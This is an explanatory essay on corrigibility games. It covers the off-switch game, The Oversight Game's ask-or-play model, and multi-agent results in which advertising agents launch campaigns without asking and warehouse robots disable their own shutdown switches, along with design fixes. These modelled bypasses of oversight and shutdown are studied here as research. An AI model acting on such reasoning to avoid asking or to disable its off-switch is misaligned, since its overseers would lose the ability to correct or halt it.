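If the assistant always waits, the human doesn't know which type of code she is approving. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and allow on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant bypasses the human half the time in this plan, which is the best one even though she makes no mistakes and both want the same outcome.

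If the assistant can tell the human everything it knows, always waiting is again one of the best plans. But a smaller improvement in what the human knows can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three operating-system versions, the best plan has the assistant always wait when the human knows only the first digit of her version number. When she knows the full number, the best plan has it run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff function may not capture everything a person wants, so a higher payoff doesn't always justify less deference. Their results cover a single decision and assume that asking carries no penalty.

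### Asking and overseeing over many steps

Asking usually has a downside. *The Oversight Game*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, models one agent and one human who interact over many steps. At each step, the agent chooses to "play" or "ask" while the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change the agent's action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and she oversees.

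The main theorem is that if the agent gains by changing from asking to playing in some state, the human doesn't lose. The key assumption is that the interaction is a Markov potential game. In such a game, when one player alone changes its policy, its value changes by exactly as much as a function that both players share. A second assumption, called ask-burden, rules out cases where the human benefits from being asked for some reason outside that function. Under these assumptions, if playing benefits the agent, the shared function rises and the human's value can't fall.

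Giving the agent and the human the same reward is the easiest way to meet both assumptions, but it makes the theorem obvious, since anything that benefits one benefits the other. A further result shows that if each player's reward at every step is within κ of a shared reward, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.1, this bound is already 4. The guarantee gives little protection in the warehouse, where a flip that helps the operator takes away most of both robots' reward.

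*The Oversight Game* includes two experiments with a shared reward that has a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. In a grid world with lava on the agent's usual route, unsafe steps fell from about 15% to zero during training, and by the end the players intervened on 28.2% of steps. In the other experiment, language models carried out tasks with tools such as smart locks and trading accounts. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones. A second language model played the human, so the experiment shows that two learners can coordinate but not that a person would respond the same way. The paper suggests, but doesn't prove, that the framework could extend to many agents.

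### From one agent to a group

Agrawal and colleagues extended the off-switch game to several agents and one human. The agents choose simultaneously whether to act, wait or switch off. The agents and the human all receive the same true payoff, but the agents may have different beliefs about it. With two agents, the payoff is u₁ if only the first agent's action goes ahead, u₂ if only the second's does, f(u₁, u₂) if both do, and 0 if neither does.

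The human knows these payoffs and chooses among the outcomes the agents have left open. If both agents wait, she can allow both actions, either one or neither. If the first agent has acted and the second is waiting, she can decide only whether the second acts too. She selects an outcome worth v with probability proportional to e^{v/β}, so she usually picks a good one but sometimes makes a mistake.

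An agent is individually corrigible if, when every other agent has switched off, waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching off. A group is corrigible if two conditions hold. First, everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent would gain by changing only its own choice. Second, in every Nash equilibrium without random choices, each agent would do at least as well by waiting.

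In this model, every group would pass the test if the human never made mistakes. When an agent waits, the human can still choose any outcome that would have been possible if it had acted or switched off, and she picks the best one. Agrawal and colleagues make this point for agents that know all the payoffs, but the reasoning also holds for agents that are uncertain about them.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that when payoffs are additive (f(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂), even with a fallible human, two individually corrigible agents each do at least as well by waiting, whatever the other does. If each agent strictly prefers to wait when alone, the only pure-strategy equilibrium is for both to wait.

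The proof relies on a property of her choice rule. Since

$$e^{(u_1+u_2)/\beta} = e^{u_1/\beta} \times e^{u_2/\beta}$$

her choice among four outcomes splits into two independent decisions, one about each agent. The second agent's contribution to the payoff is then the same whether the first acts, waits or switches off, so it drops out of the first agent's comparison. The result holds for any number of agents and almost any beliefs. Additivity would also make an operator's job easier, because she could decide about each waiting robot separately instead of comparing every combination.

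### Two agents that would each wait alone

Agrawal and colleagues use an advertising example to show how deference can break down. Two agents each control one campaign, and a marketing manager oversees both. Each agent can launch its campaign without permission, ask the manager first, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60 between them, so the joint payoff is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂.

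Each agent believes that its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The manager knows the true profits but makes mistakes, with β = 1. The threshold for a single agent is therefore 0.5, and each agent would wait if the other had scrapped its campaign.

The table gives the payoffs that the agents expect, with agent 1's first:

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
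|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

The only equilibrium without random choices is for both agents to launch. Suppose both start out willing to wait. Agent 1 expects 0.39 from waiting and 0.41 from launching, so it launches. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Agent 1 now expects −0.18 from waiting and −0.10 from launching, so it still prefers to launch.

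Each agent launches before the manager can decide, because she might run only the other agent's campaign. If agent 2 has launched and agent 1 waits, she can either add campaign 1 or leave campaign 2 running alone. Agent 1 estimates that campaign 2 alone would lose 0.48 on average, and it prevents that by launching. It gives up the benefit of her knowledge, but it estimates that her mistakes would lose more than her knowledge would gain. Agent 2 launches for the same reason, to prevent campaign 1 from running alone.

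By their own estimates, both agents end up worse off. They expect −0.10 and 0.10 from launching together, compared with 0.39 and 0.40 from waiting together. The manager, who knows the true profits, has no part in the decision. Neither agent is trying to avoid oversight for its own sake, and testing each agent alone would reveal no problem.

### How much an agent adds

What matters for an agent's deference in a group is how much its action adds to what the others are already doing. If agent 2 acts, agent 1 adds

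$$z = f(u_1,u_2) - u_2$$

Agrawal and colleagues prove that agent 1 is willing to wait in this case exactly when its belief about z passes the single-agent test. They call this the marginal contribution principle.

In the advertising example, z = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. Agent 1's mean for z is 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.384. Assuming the two profits are independent, the variance is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, so the threshold is 0.32/2 = 0.16. The mean is well above the threshold, so agent 1 launches. Agent 2's mean is 0.576 and its threshold is 0.36, so it launches too.

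Agent 1 is confident about its contribution because its pessimism about the other campaign makes its own look more valuable by comparison, and because the split budget reduces the uncertainty that would have made it wait. By the same formula, a more reliable manager would help, since with β below about 0.42 each agent would rather wait than launch when the other launches.

Even a small departure from additivity can make one robot's decision to wait or act depend on whether another is working. Suppose two robots help each other a little, so that their joint payoff is u₁ + u₂ + 0.15. The first robot expects its own work to be worth 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so it waits when alone. When the other robot is working, the first expects to add 0.55, so it acts.

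Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the additive result is "knife-edge" and that failures are "the norm" for other payoffs. They report such failures with several rules for combining payoffs, including taking the larger or the smaller of the two, but leave the plots for a longer version of the paper. Their conclusion applies to the guarantee more than to any particular group. In the same example, a robot that expected its own work to be worth 0.1 would expect to add 0.25, and would still wait when the other acted. A bonus of 0.15 changes the behaviour only of robots that were already close to the threshold.

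Deference can also fail when an agent switches itself off without asking, which prevents the manager from approving a campaign she knows to be good. However, Agrawal and colleagues say that individually corrigible agents remain corrigible together under one kind of strong interaction, in which only the two agents' joint action has any value.

### Agents unsure which game they are playing

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* analyses two simpler cases. Each agent can take one of two actions or ask a human, who picks the better action for that agent with probability p and the worse one otherwise.

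In one case, two robots are unsure which of two games they are playing. If each robot's best action in each game doesn't depend on what the other robot does, both robots ask the human when they are uncertain enough and the human is reliable enough. The paper compares them to industrial robots that don't know which resource they should process.

The behaviour is stranger when one of the possible games resembles rock-paper-scissors, so that each robot's best action depends on the other's. For some beliefs, a robot then becomes more likely to ask as the human becomes less reliable. This result comes from computing the equilibria numerically, and the paper offers no simple explanation for it. Both robots still ask over a range of beliefs, but a designer can't assume that a more reliable human will always make them defer more.

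In the other case, a defender faces an adversary, as when a program guards a computer network against an intruder. Only the defender can ask for help, and the human sees the adversary's move before she answers. If she is always right, the defender asks whenever it has any uncertainty about the relevant payoffs. If she answers at random, asking is never better than the defender's own best choice, and if she always picks the worse action, the defender never asks.

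For example, suppose the right response to an intruder earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. A defender that is 80% sure it should block the intruder will ask the human only if the human is right more than 80% of the time. A defender that is only 50% sure will ask any human who does better than chance. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* finds a similar, almost linear relation between the defender's uncertainty and the human error it tolerates, averaged over all pairs of symmetric two-action games. With more actions or more adversaries, the defender usually learns less from the human's answer, so realistic systems should show less deference, according to the paper.

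### Do the results apply to reward switches?

A robot with a reward switch doesn't need to be uncertain about anything, because it can read from the setting what earns reward. The argument for waiting therefore doesn't apply to it, however well the operator chooses.

A designer could make the argument apply by having the carrier treat the switch as evidence. Suppose the carrier's work is worth 1 to the operator on 90% of steps and −5 on the rest, perhaps because someone is in the aisle, and the carrier can't tell the two kinds of step apart. If it works on every step, it averages 0.4 per step, for a discounted total of 4. If the operator turns the switch on exactly when work would do harm, and the carrier stands still on those steps, it averages 0.9, for a total of 9.

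This carrier has a reason to repair a failing wire, because spending one step on the repair leaves it with 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, while ignoring the wire leaves it with 4. Unlike the compensated carrier, it needs no penalty or bonus to do this. But its obedience depends on how often it thinks the operator sets the switch correctly. If its estimate is below about 64%, it does better by ignoring her. A reward switch doesn't have this weakness, because the setting determines the carrier's reward even if she is often wrong. Nayebi's ranked objectives also make an agent wait without relying on its uncertainty.

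Uncertainty doesn't solve the packer's problem either. The agents in the off-switch games all share the human's objective, and their choices differ from hers only because of mistakes or missing information. But the packer loses reward when the operator halts the carrier, even if halting it is clearly right.

The failure in the advertising example does carry over, because a robot's reward can depend on which robot the operator halts. Suppose two robots each earn 1 per step when working alone but only 0.4 each when both work, because they get in each other's way. The operator wants to halt one of them permanently, which would raise the total reward from 0.8 to 1.2 per step because a halted robot still earns 0.2. If both switches work, she picks a robot at random. If only one switch works, she halts the robot it controls. Either robot can disable its own switch beforehand by giving up 1 unit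 of reward.

With γ = 0.9, the robots can expect:

| | Robot 2 leaves its switch | Robot 2 disables it |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 leaves its switch** | 6, 6 | 2, 9 |
| **Robot 1 disables it** | 9, 2 | 3, 3 |

Each robot does better by disabling its switch whatever the other does, so both disable their switches and get 3 instead of 6. A robot alone in the warehouse would leave its switch connected, because the operator would have no reason to halt it. As in the advertising example, testing each robot separately would not reveal the problem. But here the robots know all the payoffs and the operator makes no mistakes, so neither better information nor a more careful operator would help.

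Compensation can remove this incentive if it adjusts both robots' rewards. Without a flip, each robot's future is worth 4. After a flip, the program would add 2 to the halted robot's total, raising it from 2 to 4, and deduct 6 from the other's, lowering it from 10 to 4. Each robot would then get 4 by leaving its switch alone and 3 by disabling it. If the program compensated only the halted robot, a robot whose rival had left its switch connected would still gain by disabling its own, getting 9 instead of 7.

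In a simple counterpart to the additive theorem, no robot's reward depends on whether the others are working, so no robot gains or loses when the operator halts another. The designer then only has to deal with each robot's incentive to protect its own switch.

### Changing the game

Agrawal and colleagues' first suggestion for preserving deference is to make payoffs approximately additive. In a warehouse, this could mean giving robots separate aisles and stocks of parcels. That would also rule out much of the cooperation that makes a team of robots useful. The paper's example with a bonus of 0.15 shows that approximate additivity may not be enough for robots near the threshold.

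Another suggestion is to make each agent's reward account for its effects on the others, as the two-robot compensation does. Designers could also reward waiting directly. In the advertising example, a bonus of 0.05 for waiting would make waiting together an equilibrium, but launching together would remain one. A bonus of 0.1 would make waiting each agent's best choice whatever the other did. However, the bonus could encourage an agent to bring the manager proposals that aren't worth her time.

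The agents in the model choose simultaneously and without communicating. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that if the agents moved in turn, the first could credibly show that it was willing to wait. The payoffs in their example imply that this works only if agent 1 moves first. Agent 1 then waits, because agent 2 will wait as well and agent 1 can expect a payoff of 0.39 instead of −0.10. If agent 2 moves first and waits, agent 1 launches and agent 2 can expect only 0.03. Agent 2 therefore launches, and so does agent 1.

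Communication might help because the agents' beliefs conflict. Each knows that the other is more optimistic about its own campaign, but neither changes its mind because the model keeps their beliefs fixed. If they compromised on an average of zero for both campaigns and remained as uncertain as before, neither would launch in response to the other's launch. But an agent that expected to compromise might exaggerate its optimism, and Agrawal and colleagues warn that designers would have to guard against such misrepresentation. They also leave open how deference changes as agents learn from each other's behaviour. If learning makes the agents more certain without changing their minds about which campaign is better, the threshold formula implies that they will defer less.

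Apart from the additive theorem, the analysis mostly covers two agents, and it always assumes a single human. Agrawal and colleagues expect several humans to make the problem harder, since one human is equivalent to several who agree and coordinate perfectly. If the carrier and the packer had different operators who wanted different things, each robot might have reason to act before the other robot's operator could decide, as well as before its own.
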